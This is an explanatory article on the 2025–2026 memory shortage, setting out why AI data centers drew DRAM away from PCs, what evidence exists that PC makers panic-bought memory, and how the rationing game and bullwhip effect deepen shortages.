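# Panic buying by PC makers and the laptop price rises of September 2026

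## How memory reaches a PC and why it ran short

Schenker Technologies is a German company that sells laptops under its own name and the brand XMG. On 18 September 2026 it raised the starting prices of most of its current models, usually by €100 to €150 and at most by €300, as Ernicke reported in *Notebook-Preise steigen*. The memory modules in its laptops cost about six times as much as they had twelve months earlier, according to Morales (2026) in *DDR5 laptop memory prices surge 6X in 12 months*, and Schenker warned that the shortage would last through 2027. Schenker is small next to Lenovo or HP, but the shortage matters to anyone who plans to buy a PC, because every PC needs memory, three companies make most of it, and those companies now have better-paying customers in AI data centers.

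### From the wafer to the shop

"Memory" covers two kinds of chip. DRAM holds whatever a computer is working on and loses it when the power goes off. A laptop with "16 GB of RAM" has 16 GB of DRAM, and DDR5 is the current generation for PCs and servers. NAND flash stores files in solid-state drives (SSDs) and keeps them without power. Both kinds have run short, but retail prices have risen far more for DRAM.

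DRAM chips are made on silicon wafers, thin discs 30 cm across that each hold hundreds of small rectangles called dies. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer over months. Then the maker cuts out the dies, tests them and packages the good ones. A factory can start only a limited number of wafers a month, and the supply of memory depends on that number and on how many working bits each wafer yields.

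Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States dominate the DRAM market. In the second quarter of 2026, Samsung took 39.4% of the industry's revenue, SK Hynix 24.9% and Micron 23.3%, according to *DRAM Industry Revenue Rises 59.5% QoQ in 2Q26* (2026) by TrendForce, a Taiwanese market research firm. Together they took nearly 88% of the quarter's $154.7 billion. Most of the rest went to CXMT, a Chinese maker. Its share has grown by six percentage points in a year to 10%, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in *Memory Companies Have Destroyed the Consumer Market* (Burke, Williams and Thang, 2026), from the American hardware outlet Gamers Nexus.

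Memory chips usually reach a PC on a module, a small circuit board that carries several of them. Desktops take a long module, the DIMM. Many laptops take a shorter one, the SO-DIMM, whose price Schenker complained about. Servers take RDIMMs, which have an extra chip to steady the signals so that one machine can hold far more memory. Some thin laptops have no module because the manufacturer solders low-power DRAM to the main board, so the buyer can't change the amount of memory later.

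The three big chip makers assemble modules themselves and also sell chips to module makers such as G.Skill, which sell modules under their own brands. Large PC brands negotiate directly with the chip makers. System builders, which assemble and sell PCs from bought-in parts, more often buy from a module maker or distributor, as do shops that sell boxed pairs of modules ("kits") to people who build their own PCs. Each intermediary adds a margin and, in a shortage, may prefer to sell to another customer.

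Chip makers authorize some distributors, while independent distributors find stock wherever they can. Hartware's guest article *AI Infrastructure Is Reshaping the Server Memory Supply Chain* (2026) recommends independent distributors as a second source when authorized ones run out of stock. It also promotes one of them by name, so this advice deserves some suspicion. The article's warning to purchasing departments is sounder, since a quoted price does not guarantee that the seller has the goods.

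### Contract, spot and reserved supply

Two companies can pay quite different prices for the same module in the same week because they buy in different ways. A large buyer agrees a contract price with the memory maker, usually for a month or a quarter. The spot price is the price of chips or modules for immediate delivery, and it can change daily. A long-term agreement reserves supply for a year or more.

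Suppose a large brand and a builder of a few hundred PCs a month both need memory modules in the middle of a quarter. The brand settled its price weeks ago, and the memory maker wants to keep it as a customer because it will place another large order in three months. The builder buys from a distributor at that day's price, if the distributor has stock. It buys too little to get a contract and often has too little cash to buy far ahead. Buying at spot prices can suit small firms in a glut, since those prices tend to fall before contract prices do, but they also rise first in a shortage.

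A contract only delays a price increase until the next negotiation, and in 2026 those negotiations went badly for buyers. Average DRAM selling prices rose by 47% in the second quarter and NAND flash prices by 63%, according to figures from the market research firm IDC that La Rocco reported in *Speicherkrise*. TrendForce expected contract prices for conventional DRAM (all DRAM except the stacked memory in AI accelerators) to rise by another 13–18% in the third quarter. It called this a moderation and said one reason was that PC and smartphone makers could hardly afford further increases.

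A large buyer's main advantage is the quantity it can get. When orders exceed supply, a supplier divides its output among its customers, a practice called allocation, and serves the biggest and most committed first. Samsung told investors that it had finalized agreements with its five largest data center customers and was close to terms with five more. It plans to put roughly 60% to 70% of its total capacity into long-term contracts. A PC maker without such a contract must share the remaining 30% to 40% with every other buyer that lacks one.

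Burke and colleagues, who collected these statements, conclude that the manufacturers now allocate 50–70% of their output to between five and sixteen customers each, but their evidence does not fully support this. Micron's sixteen agreements cover only 20% of its DRAM so far, and several of the higher percentages, including those of the flash makers SanDisk and Kioxia, are plans for 2027 or 2028. Still, memory makers used to sell mostly by the quarter, and they are now committing a growing part of their output for three to five years.

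Early in 2026, IDC expected the memory shortage to shift market share markedly toward the largest global PC brands, according to iTiger's *IDC Forecasts 11.3% Drop in Global PC Shipments for 2026*. This forecast is about sales and doesn't directly measure what small builders pay. Such measurements are scarce because contract terms and builders' invoices aren't public.

### Why AI takes memory from PCs

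An AI processor can calculate faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) supplies data faster by stacking DRAM dies and placing the stack right beside the processor, with a very wide connection between them. These dies share wafer capacity with laptop DRAM, so a factory that uses more wafers for HBM has fewer left for DDR5 unless it can expand.

HBM also needs more silicon per gigabyte than conventional DRAM. TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply Gives Suppliers Greater Pricing Power in HBM* (2026) provides the shares in the table, and the last column is calculated by dividing them. At the end of 2025, for example, HBM used 18% of the wafers but supplied 8% of the bits, and conventional DRAM accounted for the rest of both.

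| End of year | HBM's share of the top three suppliers' DRAM wafers | HBM's share of DRAM bits | Conventional bits per wafer, as a multiple of HBM's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about 18% | about 8% | 2.5 |
| 2026 | about 22% | about 9% | 2.9 |
| 2027 (forecast) | about 30% | about 13% | 2.9 |

The last column is rough, because TrendForce rounds its shares and may not measure wafers and bits over exactly the same set of suppliers. It still agrees well with the industry's usual rule that a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times the wafer area of a gigabyte of DDR5. Samsung's forecast is close to TrendForce's. Its executive vice president Kim Taewoo said in September 2026 that HBM would grow from about 20% of the world's DRAM wafer capacity to nearly 30% in 2027, according to *三星：明年HBM将占DRAM产能近30%，传统内存供应或进一步收紧* (卜, 2026) on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

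If HBM's share of wafers rises from 20% to 30%, conventional DRAM's share falls from 80% to 70%, a loss of one eighth. 卜 argues that conventional DRAM may lose two to three times as much as this shift suggests, because HBM uses so much silicon. But the shares already measure wafers, so this counts the silicon twice. The factor of three applies to gigabytes, since each additional gigabyte of HBM uses silicon that could have made about three gigabytes of conventional DRAM.

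World output of conventional DRAM can grow even as HBM takes a larger share of the total. TrendForce's *AI Wave & DRAM Deficits* puts DRAM supply growth in 2027 at 24%, measured in bits. If HBM's share of those bits rises from 9% to 13%, conventional DRAM still grows by about 18% or 19%. PC makers run short of memory because demand for conventional DRAM grows faster than that, and much of the new demand also comes from AI.

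AI data centers contain many ordinary processors as well as AI chips, and the ordinary ones use DDR5, a source of demand that attention to HBM tends to hide. Software agents, which carry out long tasks with many steps, give these processors more scheduling, data preparation and memory management to do. In AI servers, one ordinary processor used to serve eight AI chips. TrendForce (2026) reported in May that the ratio was moving toward one to four, and that Nvidia's NVL72 rack has one for every two. Each processor needs its own server memory.

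TrendForce estimates that a wafer of DDR5 for 64 GB server modules has brought in more revenue and profit than a wafer of HBM since the first quarter of 2026. Manufacturers fix HBM prices once a year, so these lagged behind as quarterly contract prices for ordinary DRAM rose sharply. PC buyers benefit very little from the incentive this gives manufacturers to move wafers back from HBM to DDR5, because the more profitable DDR5 is the kind used in server modules (RDIMMs), and PC makers have to bid against cloud companies for it. TrendForce found that in the second quarter, suppliers' stocks were at historic lows and most of the additional supply went to servers.

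Cloud companies can bid very high for memory. TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) forecasts that their total capital spending will rise by 98% in 2026 and another 50% in 2027, with DRAM and NAND flash taking 47% of it in 2026 and 68% in 2027. For every $100 these companies spend in 2026, $47 goes on memory; in 2027 they would spend $150, including $102 on memory. Spending on everything else, from processors to buildings, would fall from $53 to $48. The companies may balk before then, but the estimate shows how much of the AI boom's money is now competing for the same chips.

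The memory shortage affects AI companies as well as PC makers. In August TrendForce reported that Nvidia had halved the capacity of one kind of low-power memory module in its next generation of hardware. Nvidia was also considering less advanced HBM for a later product, partly because the general DRAM shortage would limit the wafers available for HBM in 2027. But a company that can redesign its product around the shortage and still sell every unit is better placed than a laptop maker.

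The broadest measure of how much memory is left for other buyers is IDC's December 2026 estimate, which Gangwar (2026) reported for Android Authority in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*. It found that buyers with supply agreements and AI customers with fixed orders have claimed roughly half of DRAM and NAND flash manufacturing capacity. That half may not all go to AI, because supply agreements can cover other customers too. Micron, for example, says its own agreements span end markets.

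I-Connect007's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* reports that TrendForce had already found in September 2025 that the three big suppliers were giving their advanced capacity mainly to server DRAM and HBM, crowding out PCs and phones. More factories would help, but a memory factory commonly takes around three years to go from groundbreaking to full output. The company has to put up the building and its cleanroom, wait for equipment, install it, and then raise the proportion of working chips to a profitable level. A factory approved when prices jumped in the autumn of 2025 would therefore do little to help before 2028, which is also when IDC expects the first relief. Until then, the big three will get most of their growth in output by moving existing lines to newer processes that fit more bits on a wafer. TrendForce expects only modest increases in the number of wafers they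 start in 2026 and 2027, some of them in cleanrooms bought or taken over from other products.

In earlier memory shortages, prices spiked, manufacturers expanded, supply overshot and prices collapsed. IDC (2026) argued in June that this cycle has ended, because each new AI service adds to demand, which does not drop back between quarters. IDC may be right, but people tend to believe this at the top of a cycle, and the new capacity that used to end such shortages has not yet had time to come online.

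### How much dearer desktop memory became

Figures for the price rise differ, mostly because they have different starting points. The German site ComputerBase samples retail prices every month and compares them with mid-September 2025. Günsch reported in *Speicherpreise im Check* that by mid-September 2026 the site's average price for desktop memory kits in Germany had risen 370%, to 4.7 times its level a year earlier. Hard drive and SSD prices had more than doubled.

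Gamers Nexus, which tracks a sample of listings in US dollars, found nearly the same increase over the same period, with 32 GB DDR5 kits up an average of 363% since September 2025. The price of 64 GB of fast DDR5 rose even more, from $240 to between $1,300 and $1,400. DDR4, the previous generation, rose by 294%, so people who hoped to make do with an older machine also face much higher memory prices.

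A third series, in Niederste-Berg's *Noch kein Ende in Sicht* (2026), follows German DDR5 prices for the site Hardwareluxx from July 2025 to August 2026. The article's summary gives a rise of up to 486%, but Digital Citizen's *DDR5 RAM Prices in Germany Rise to Nearly Five Times July 2025* (2026) shows that this is the level of an index set at 100% in July 2025. Memory cost about 4.9 times as much as in that month, an increase of 386%. In all three series, prices therefore rose to between 4.6 and 4.9 times their old level. Schenker's higher figure, about six times, is for the SO-DIMMs that a laptop maker buys.

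Shop prices for memory made most of their rise before the average prices that DRAM makers charged caught up. German retail prices more than quadrupled between September 2025 and January 2026 and then levelled off, according to 3DCenter data reported by Notebookcheck (2026). They fell by 7% in March, did not change in April, and rose by 1% in both May and June. In July Günsch found that they were clearly rising again. In the spring quarter, while shop prices were nearly flat, IDC recorded a 47% rise in DRAM makers' average price. Shop prices, like spot prices, respond quickly to a shortage. A small builder who bought memory as needed would therefore have faced the worst of the increase in the winter, while a large brand with quarterly contracts had some months before its prices rose too.

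## What was reported about PC makers' panic buying

Large PC brands had some warning of higher memory prices, which gave them an obvious reason to buy early. In November 2025 DigiTimes, a Taiwanese electronics industry newspaper, reported that they were panic buying memory. Han and Li, in *Memory panic buying grips tech industry as shortage extends to 2027*, wrote that brands such as Asus and MSI, two Taiwanese makers of laptops, motherboards and graphics cards, had been "aggressively stocking up".

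Many readers outside Taiwan heard the story second-hand. Maruccia retold it for the technology site TechSpot in *System builders are panic-buying memory, and it could spark a chip shortage*, writing that PC makers would probably keep overspending on memory throughout the fourth quarter and that this could help stretch the shortage into 2027.

### A story from November 2025

TechSpot published Maruccia's article in the second half of November 2025. Maruccia writes of products postponed from the last quarter of 2025 to "next year", and a reader commenting below the article looks forward to the Black Friday sales, which fell on 28 November. The web address of the DigiTimes original contains the date 14 November 2025, and by 17 November Hofer (2025), in *AI boom leads to storage shortages and price increases*, had retold the story for the online retailer Galaxus. An undated copy of Maruccia's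 article is easy to mistake for news from September 2026, because Schenker gave much the same warning about 2027 ten months later.

DigiTimes attributed the stockpiling to unnamed "market sources", and several other sites repeated the claim within days. Tom's Hardware's *Asus, MSI, other manufacturers panic-buying RAM stocks* gives the fullest account. It reports that Asus and MSI were adding to their usual contract purchases by buying heavily on the spot market, where large companies normally buy only when demand is unexpectedly high. Zuhair, in *Memory Markets Have Entered a “Panic Buying” Phase*, and the news site Fudzilla gave similar accounts. All of these go back to DigiTimes, so together they are about as strong as evidence as one article with anonymous sources. Neither Maruccia nor Tom's Hardware says how many modules either company bought or planned to buy.

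If Asus and MSI did buy memory on the spot market, that matters more than the word "panic", because it suggests that their usual suppliers no longer filled their orders in full. Acer's chief executive said memory prices rose 30–50% between the third quarter and the middle of the fourth. TrendForce's *Acer and ASUS Reportedly to Pass Surging Memory Costs to PCs* (2025) cites an unnamed industry executive who said a 16 GB DDR5 module went from $40 in July to $105 in October and $180 in November. By November, the executive said, contract pricing had stopped and spot prices were jumping several times a day. A company with enough memory on contract had no reason to buy in such a market.

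The word "panic" came from journalists. Han and Li used it in their headline and first sentence, Maruccia and Zuhair used it in their headlines, and Tom's Hardware also applied it to memory makers. None of them quotes a purchasing manager who admits to panicking. If "panic buying" means buying more than current production needs for fear of shortages or higher prices, the useful evidence is how much memory a company held and how fast it was using it. Asus had given some figures three days before the DigiTimes report.

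### What Asus had in stock

Asus held its earnings call on 11 November 2025, according to Chen and Kuo's *ASUS AI servers near 20% of 3Q25 revenue*. An analyst asked how the company was managing its inventory now that memory and SSD prices had surged. An executive replied that Asus had roughly two months of components at the end of the third quarter and close to two months of finished goods in retail channels, or about four months in total. HotHardware's *ASUS Issues PC Price Hike Warning Amid DRAM & NAND Shortage* attributes the company's remarks about memory on this call to its co-chief executive Hu.

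Asus could use only the components, about nine weeks' worth, to build new laptops. The finished goods already had memory installed, so they only gave Asus more time before it had to raise prices. The question was about memory and storage, but the answer covered components in general, so Asus may have held more or less than nine weeks of DRAM.

The number got smaller as journalists repeated it. Tom's Hardware reported two months for production stock and finished products, which most readers will take as the total. Zuhair and Fudzilla wrote of a "few weeks". Zuhair also wrote that nobody had anticipated the DRAM shortage, but Asus had told investors that it noticed supply tightening early in 2025 and began to increase its component stocks well in advance. It was ready to increase them further "if needed", but did not say by how much.

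By its own account, Asus began stockpiling months before anyone wrote of panic, but its accounts show no sudden surge. Its inventory turnover, the average number of days that goods stay in stock, was 98 days in the third quarter, compared with 101 in the second according to Quartr's *ASUS (2357) Q2 2025 earnings summary*. A very large stockpile of memory would have raised this figure. A moderate one might not have, because Acer estimated that memory made up only 8–10% of the cost of a PC's parts. If memory made up a similar share of Asus's inventory, doubling the memory would have added eight to ten days, which changes in other parts could easily have hidden. The third quarter also ended on 30 September, before most of the buying that DigiTimes described.

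An estimate from the broker KGI comes closer to the right dates. On 20 November, its *Server demand to strengthen; PC & smartphone demand to weaken in 2026F* (2025) put the memory stocks of most PC brands at around three months. Asus had two months of components in September, so this would fit a build-up of several weeks during the autumn. But KGI's figure was for the whole industry rather than Asus alone, and neither company gave a normal level for comparison. KGI also expected the contract price of a DDR5 chip to rise from $8.90 to $17.20 over the following year. A purchasing manager who believed that forecast would have bought as much as the company could pay for and store, even without panicking.

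### Sellers who stopped quoting prices

Buyers had reason for alarm in early October 2025, when the leading Korean and American DRAM makers, almost certainly Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, stopped issuing new quotes to business customers for about a week. TrendForce's *Korea, U.S. DRAM Giants Reportedly Halt Pricing for a Week* (2025) relays this from the Taiwanese business press. The chip makers had also cut the time a quote stayed valid from a full quarter to less than a month, so PC makers could plan their memory costs only a few weeks ahead.

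ADATA, the world's second-largest module maker, and its Taiwanese rival Team Group also suspended price quotes, for the first time since 2017. ADATA then extended its suspension to mid-October. Zuhair was probably describing the same practice when he wrote in November that several suppliers, which he did not name, had stopped quoting. Maruccia noted that SK Hynix had confirmed it had sold its entire memory capacity through at least late 2026.

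A seller that halts quotes still makes the deliveries already agreed, but it can wait before selling more. ADATA said that chips were severely short and that it needed to manage its inventory and adjust its allocation. This is believable, but a module maker also earns more on the chips it holds if it sells them after the next price rise, and ADATA's chairman, Simon Chen, was predicting a boom through 2026. So while buyers were supposedly hoarding, some sellers were also holding stock back. Industry insiders cited in the same report said that these halts convince customers that prices will keep rising, and that some then order early or panic buy.

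Tom's Hardware reports that by November some Japanese retailers were limiting how much memory each customer could buy, because their own deliveries had become so small. It also reports that some makers of memory kits postponed new models until 2026.

### Acer and HP at the end of 2025

In December, Acer's chairman and chief executive, Jason Chen, described stockpiling as an industry-wide practice, with PC makers buying components for the coming quarters early to lock in lower prices. TechSpot reported his remarks, including his complaint that such purchases made demand harder to judge. Chen is a better source than the unnamed market sources DigiTimes cited, because he spoke under his own name about a business he knows from the inside. The buying he described sounds more like hedging than panic, and by then Acer and Asus had finished most of their restocking for the holidays.

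At the prices TrendForce relayed, a company that hedged by buying a 16 GB module in July instead of November saved $140. For 100,000 laptops with one module each, the saving was $14 million.

The executive who gave those module prices told the Taiwanese outlet Mirror Daily that HP had turned to Chinese DRAM suppliers after failing to negotiate supply in South Korea, and had bought modules at $200 each, five times the July price. Spot prices then rose to between $200 and $220. TrendForce relayed the account in mid-December. It rests on one anonymous person, who may well work for a competitor and who also blamed aggressive buying by the big cloud companies. Even if every detail is true, a company that pays five times the old price after its usual suppliers have turned it down probably needs the modules for production, so this desperate buying isn't much evidence of a growing stockpile.

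The same executive warned that a 16 GB module could reach $300 in the first quarter of 2026. In March, MSI's president, Jeans Huang, put the price at $170 to $180, with some spot deals at $200. Prices were lower than feared, at least for a few months, and a company that rushed to buy at the December peak would have done better to wait.

### How the stockpiles ran down in 2026

The November 2025 reports named MSI but gave no figure for its memory stock. In March 2026, Huang told investors that MSI had one to two months of secure memory stock, according to 3DTested. The company was seeking supply contracts of three to five years to depend less on spot prices, which lends some support to the claim that it had been buying on the spot market.

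One to two months is well below the three months that KGI had estimated for most brands in November, but the two figures cover different companies, so they do not prove a decline. MSI was nevertheless acting like a company short of parts. Chen reported in *MSI to increase gaming product prices by up to 30%* that it planned to prioritize expensive gaming and business products, although cheaper models had made up more than 30% of its range. Its chairman, Joseph Hsu, said that shipments would now depend on the supply of graphics processors instead of seasonal peaks in demand, so MSI had to ration these as well as memory.

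The evidence that memory stocks were declining is more direct for Asus. Zuhair wrote in *ASUS Is Gearing Up for One of Its Biggest Ever PC Price Hikes* that Asus and other PC makers were running out of the memory they had stockpiled and were raising prices aggressively after a period of restraint. This fits Asus's statement in November 2025 that its stocks could protect it for a few months, but that a longer shortage would affect its prices.

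By the summer, PC makers were looking for new suppliers. TrendForce's *PC Brands Expand Chinese Memory Adoption Amid Rising Costs* (2026), published on 7 July, describes Asus, MSI, Gigabyte and Acer speeding up their work to certify and adopt Chinese memory and storage, as Lenovo had already done on a larger scale. The stated motive was cost, and a company with a large stock of memory bought at 2025 prices would have had less reason to hurry.

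The clearest case of stockpiling in mid-2026 is that of Apacer, a Taiwanese module maker. It had built up $383 million of memory and raised another $124 million to secure more, according to Uko (2026) in *DRAM chip supply to module makers could drop by more than 70%*. The title comes from a warning by Apacer's chief executive about 2027. Buying far ahead is a sensible way for a module maker to stay in business if it expects to lose most of its chip supply, though it also fits the definition of panic buying.

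Apacer's $383 million total partly reflects higher prices. If its costs rose as much as German shop prices for desktop memory, about 4.7-fold in a year, that sum bought only as much memory as about $80 million would have in the summer of 2025. The estimate is rough, since Apacer buys chips instead of finished kits and may have bought many of them before prices peaked. In PC makers' accounts, too, the value of the memory in a warehouse can quadruple while the number of modules stays the same, so a rise in inventory measured in dollars is weak evidence of hoarding.

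### Scarcity or hoarding in September 2026

KB Securities, a South Korean broker, estimated on 7 September 2026 that Samsung and SK Hynix held less than ten days' stock of memory chips, according to 卜 in *韩国券商：三星、SK海力士存储芯片库存不足10天，明年或现史上最严重短缺*. At that level, a company ships chips almost as soon as it has tested and packaged them. Kim Dong-won, KB's head of research, expected demand for both DRAM and NAND flash to exceed supply by more than ten percentage points in 2027, and thought the two companies might run out of memory to sell.

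KB was also recommending both companies' shares, which had fallen 38% from their high within three months, so it had an interest in a dramatic shortage. Other figures from the same weeks also suggest a shortage, but they too come from the sellers' side of the market or from coverage written for investors. Edaily's *'삼전닉스 반등' 걱정된다면 보세요…AI 우려 무색 '주문 폭주'* (2026) reported that the main memory makers were meeting only about 60% of their customers' demand and that orders were still growing.

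On 1 October, *Memory shortage deepens, extending boom for Korean chipmakers* (Moon, 2026) reported that Micron expected the shortage to worsen through 2028 and had already committed more than 75% of its planned output for its 2027 financial year. A PC maker that had reserved nothing could therefore bid for less than a quarter of that output. The multi-year agreements that Burke and colleagues described cover far less than 75%, so many of Micron's commitments are presumably shorter or very recent.

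These numbers show that memory was hard to get, but not whether anyone was hoarding it, because Samsung's stock falls by the same amount whether a customer builds the chips into laptops next week or stores them for a year. The 60% figure has a similar weakness, since customers who expect to receive only part of an order may order more than they need.

The available inventory figures do not show PC makers hoarding memory in September 2026. Asus's figure dated from September 2025, and MSI's, from March 2026, was low. Apacer's stockpile was recent and large, but Apacer makes memory modules, not PCs. More likely, the PC makers bought ahead in 2025, used up much of that memory, and then ran short like everyone else without a reserved supply. If a large hidden reserve existed, cloud companies would be likelier owners than PC makers, because they were buying far more memory and could better afford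 to leave it unused.

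## Why stockpiling deepens a shortage

PC makers added to the demand that was pushing up memory prices when they built up stocks in 2025, though they had probably used most of that extra memory by September 2026. Stockpiling increases orders in two ways. A company that wants a larger reserve buys more memory than it uses, at least for a time. A company that expects to receive only part of its order may also order more than it wants, so total orders overstate how much memory buyers want.

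### Four more weeks of stock

Suppose a laptop maker uses the same amount of memory every week and keeps eight weeks of stock. In a 13-week quarter it buys 13 weeks' worth. If its managers get nervous and decide to hold twelve weeks of stock by the end of the next quarter, it must buy 17 weeks' worth, 31% more than it uses. After that it goes back to buying 13. If the managers later decide to return to eight weeks, the company buys only nine weeks' worth in the quarter when it runs down the surplus, even though it still builds as many laptops as before.

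Stockpiling by one PC maker makes little difference, but its competitors see the same news and may stockpile too. If PC makers bought a fifth of the world's DRAM (a round number for illustration) and all of them added four weeks of stock in the same quarter, total demand that quarter would rise by about 6%. Suppliers with spare capacity could meet that increase. In late 2025 they had little or none, so the chips one company stockpiled left fewer for other companies' production, and prices rose until some buyers gave up.

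Buying early still makes sense for each individual company while prices are rising, as ITdaily's *Memory manufacturers to ban hoarding in an attempt to stabilize the market* points out.

### The rationing game

The standard account of inflated orders is *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997), a study by three Stanford researchers of what they called the bullwhip effect. Companies' orders to their suppliers vary more than their own sales do, and the variation grows with each step back toward the factory. Procter & Gamble, for example, found that distributors' orders for diapers varied more than consumer demand could explain. The paper also mentions DRAM, whose market already had a reputation for being far more volatile than the computer market.

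They trace the effect to four kinds of behaviour, all of them reasonable for the company concerned. Companies treat a jump in sales as a sign of more to come, combine small orders into large ones, buy ahead when the price is low, and exaggerate their orders when they expect a shortage. Lee and his co-authors call this exaggeration the rationing game. It arises when a supplier allocates scarce output in proportion to orders, so that each buyer receives:

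capacity × its own order ÷ all orders

Suppose five PC makers need 100 units of memory each, and the supplier can make only 400 and divides them in proportion to orders. If all five order what they need, each gets 80. If one orders 125 while the others still order 100, it gets about 95 and the others get about 76. This gives the others a reason to order 125 too, but once all five do, each gets 80 again.

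| What the makers order | Total orders | What each receives | Apparent shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All order 100 | 500 | 80 | 100 |
| One orders 125, four order 100 | 525 | about 95 for the one, 76 for the others | 125 |
| All order 125 | 625 | 80 | 225 |

No maker has gained anything, but the shortage now looks more than twice as bad as it is, and orders can keep growing. If a maker's four competitors order 100 units each, it can get its full 100 by ordering 133. If all five order 133, the best order for each rises to 178, and in the next round to 237. With these numbers, the best order rises by a third every round, as long as makers face no penalty for exaggerating. After three rounds the supplier has orders for almost 1,200 units, but it still makes 400 and delivers 80 to each customer.

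In the model that Lee and colleagues analyze, exaggerating an order has a cost because buyers must order before anyone knows how much the supplier will produce. If production goes well, a buyer receives everything it asked for and has to pay to store the surplus. Without rationing, the buyer would face the newsvendor problem, in which a seller must decide how many newspapers to buy in the morning before knowing how many people will want one. The buyer should order enough to cover demand with probability *p* ÷ (*p* + *h*), where *p* is the cost of running short by one unit and *h* is the cost of a leftover unit. If a lost sale costs nine times as much as a leftover, the order should cover demand nine times out of ten. Lee and colleagues prove that when buyers expect rationing, each orders more than this, even though all of them know that the others are doing the same.

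For a laptop maker, *p* is large compared with *h*, because without a memory module it can't ship a laptop that sells for many times the module's price, but it can use a spare module next month. Being honest doesn't protect it either, since the honest makers in the example got 76 units instead of 80.

Lee and colleagues stress that this happens even when buyers are rational, so telling purchasing managers to calm down won't cure it. Experiments suggest that ordinary error adds to the problem. In the "beer game", volunteers run a shop, a factory and the companies between them, and they tend to keep ordering because they lose track of the beer already on its way. Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue ran a version without any of the four causes. Players knew the pattern of customer demand, prices stayed constant and nobody had to ration. Orders still swung more widely than sales, according to the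 review of this research in *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings* (2026).

### Who goes short

The five makers in the example fare equally well because they are the same size and can all inflate their orders without limit, but real buyers differ in both respects. Sanabria (2026), in *Supply Chain Networks*, extends the rationing game to buyers that can each order only up to a limit. When a single supplier runs short, buyers with enough room to inflate their orders get everything they need. But a buyer that was already ordering up to its limit gets no more than it would have if everyone had ordered honestly, and usually less. The limit in the model is a company's production capacity, though for a small PC builder it is more likely to be cash.

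Inflated orders can also spread a shortage to suppliers that had none. In one of Sanabria's examples, a large customer needs 20 units and buys half from each of two suppliers, while a small customer needs 10 and buys only from the second. An accident cuts the first supplier's capacity to 5. If neither customer inflates its orders, the large one gets 15 units and the small one gets its full 10. But if the large customer doubles its orders to both suppliers, the second supplier, which can make 22.5 units, has orders for 30 and starts to ration. The large customer then gets all 20 units it needs, and the small one gets only 7.5.

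The two customers together receive 27.5 units, compared with 25 under honest ordering, because the inflated orders put the second supplier's spare capacity to use. Sanabria proves that exaggeration never lowers total deliveries in his model, though it changes who gets them. This result is less reassuring for the memory market, where suppliers had hardly any spare capacity. The model also assumes that no company takes delivery of more than it needs, so it does not cover the four extra weeks of stock described above.

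By the autumn of 2026, the smallest buyers could hardly take part in the over-ordering. A Japanese electronics distributor stopped accepting new customers because it could not fully supply its existing ones (Wang, 2026, *Japanese distributor turns away new customers as DDR5 prices double*), so a builder that had lost its usual supplier could not place even an exaggerated order there. Purism, a small American maker of privacy-focused laptops and phones, was buying as few as five memory chips at a time and getting some of them on eBay (Pritchard, 2026, *Memory Chip Shortage Pushes Purism to Buy as Few as Five Chips*). The chief executive of the module maker Team Group expects conditions in 2027 in which "even money can't buy goods" (Herbst, 2026, *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*). He sells memory and benefits from such warnings, but the fear of getting nothing at any price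 does lead buyers to exaggerate their orders.

### False orders and new factories

A supplier that plans its capacity from the orders it receives may build the wrong amount. In the example where all five makers order 125, orders exceed capacity by 225 units. If the supplier expanded by that much, it could make 625 units for customers who need 500, and a fifth of its capacity would stand idle as soon as they stopped inflating their orders. Lee and colleagues conclude that orders placed during a shortage are a poor guide to how much a manufacturer should build, and can be worse than no information.

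Chip makers are especially exposed to this mistake because they react slowly. Ulrich, Mester and colleagues (2025) write in *True Demand Framework for Demand and Inventory Transparency within Semiconductor Supply Chains* that production alone can take six months and a new factory takes years. By the time the new chips arrive, the false orders behind them may have disappeared. Most of these researchers work for the German chip maker Infineon and one works for its Dutch competitor NXP, so they see the problem from the chip makers' side.

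As a remedy, Ulrich and colleagues propose a monthly survey in which companies at every stage of the supply chain report their demand and stocks. Encryption would allow the answers to be combined without anyone, including the organizers, seeing what any one company had written. A PC maker could then admit that it needed only 100 units without losing its share of the next delivery. However, a company with a large stock still gains little by helping its suppliers plan, and Ulrich and colleagues accept that some participants might manipulate their answers.

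A manufacturer misled by false orders may then distrust real ones and build too little capacity, which makes the next shortage worse. Memory makers therefore want to know how much demand is genuine before they pay for a factory.

### What happened in earlier shortages

For two decades there was a good theory of the rationing game but almost no data to test it. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect* (Bray, Yao and colleagues, 2019) provided the first hard evidence, using records from 73 large Chinese supermarkets that drew on one warehouse in Shanghai. The records cover 1,370 days and 123 items such as detergent, shampoo and toilet paper. Store staff could see how much the warehouse had left. A store had a 9.6% chance of ordering an item on a day when the warehouse had a normal stock of it, and a 12.8% chance when the warehouse's stock was in its lowest tenth. Stores therefore ordered about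 a third more often just as the item was running out.

Some of this gap could come from busy weeks that emptied the shelves and the warehouse together. But the researchers fitted a detailed model of the stores' decisions, in which these runs on the warehouse increased the bullwhip effect by between 6% and 19%, so they account for a fairly small part of it.

The warehouse filled orders as they arrived, usually completely or not at all. A store therefore gained nothing by ordering two weeks' supply in the hope of getting one. The stores wanted everything they ordered, before other stores could take it. Bray and colleagues call this hoarding, as distinct from the deceit in the 1997 model. A memory supplier that stops false orders may therefore still face a rush of genuine ones.

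Evidence from the chip shortage of 2020–2022 is closer to the present case but less precise. Urbańczyk (2022), in *The Amplification of the Bullwhip Effect in the Electronics Industry*, compared the accounts of 12 Warsaw-listed electronics makers for 2019, before the pandemic, and 2021, when some chips took a year to arrive. Despite the shortage, the value of the materials they held doubled, while their revenue rose by only 17%. Their stocks of materials grew from 35 days to 60.

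Higher chip prices explain part of the rise, but probably not most of it. Materials and energy make up around 80% of costs in this industry in Poland, so if material prices had risen by 70%, the companies' profits would have collapsed or their own prices would have risen sharply. But their operating profit fell by 8%, and the industry's selling prices rose by about 4% in 2021.

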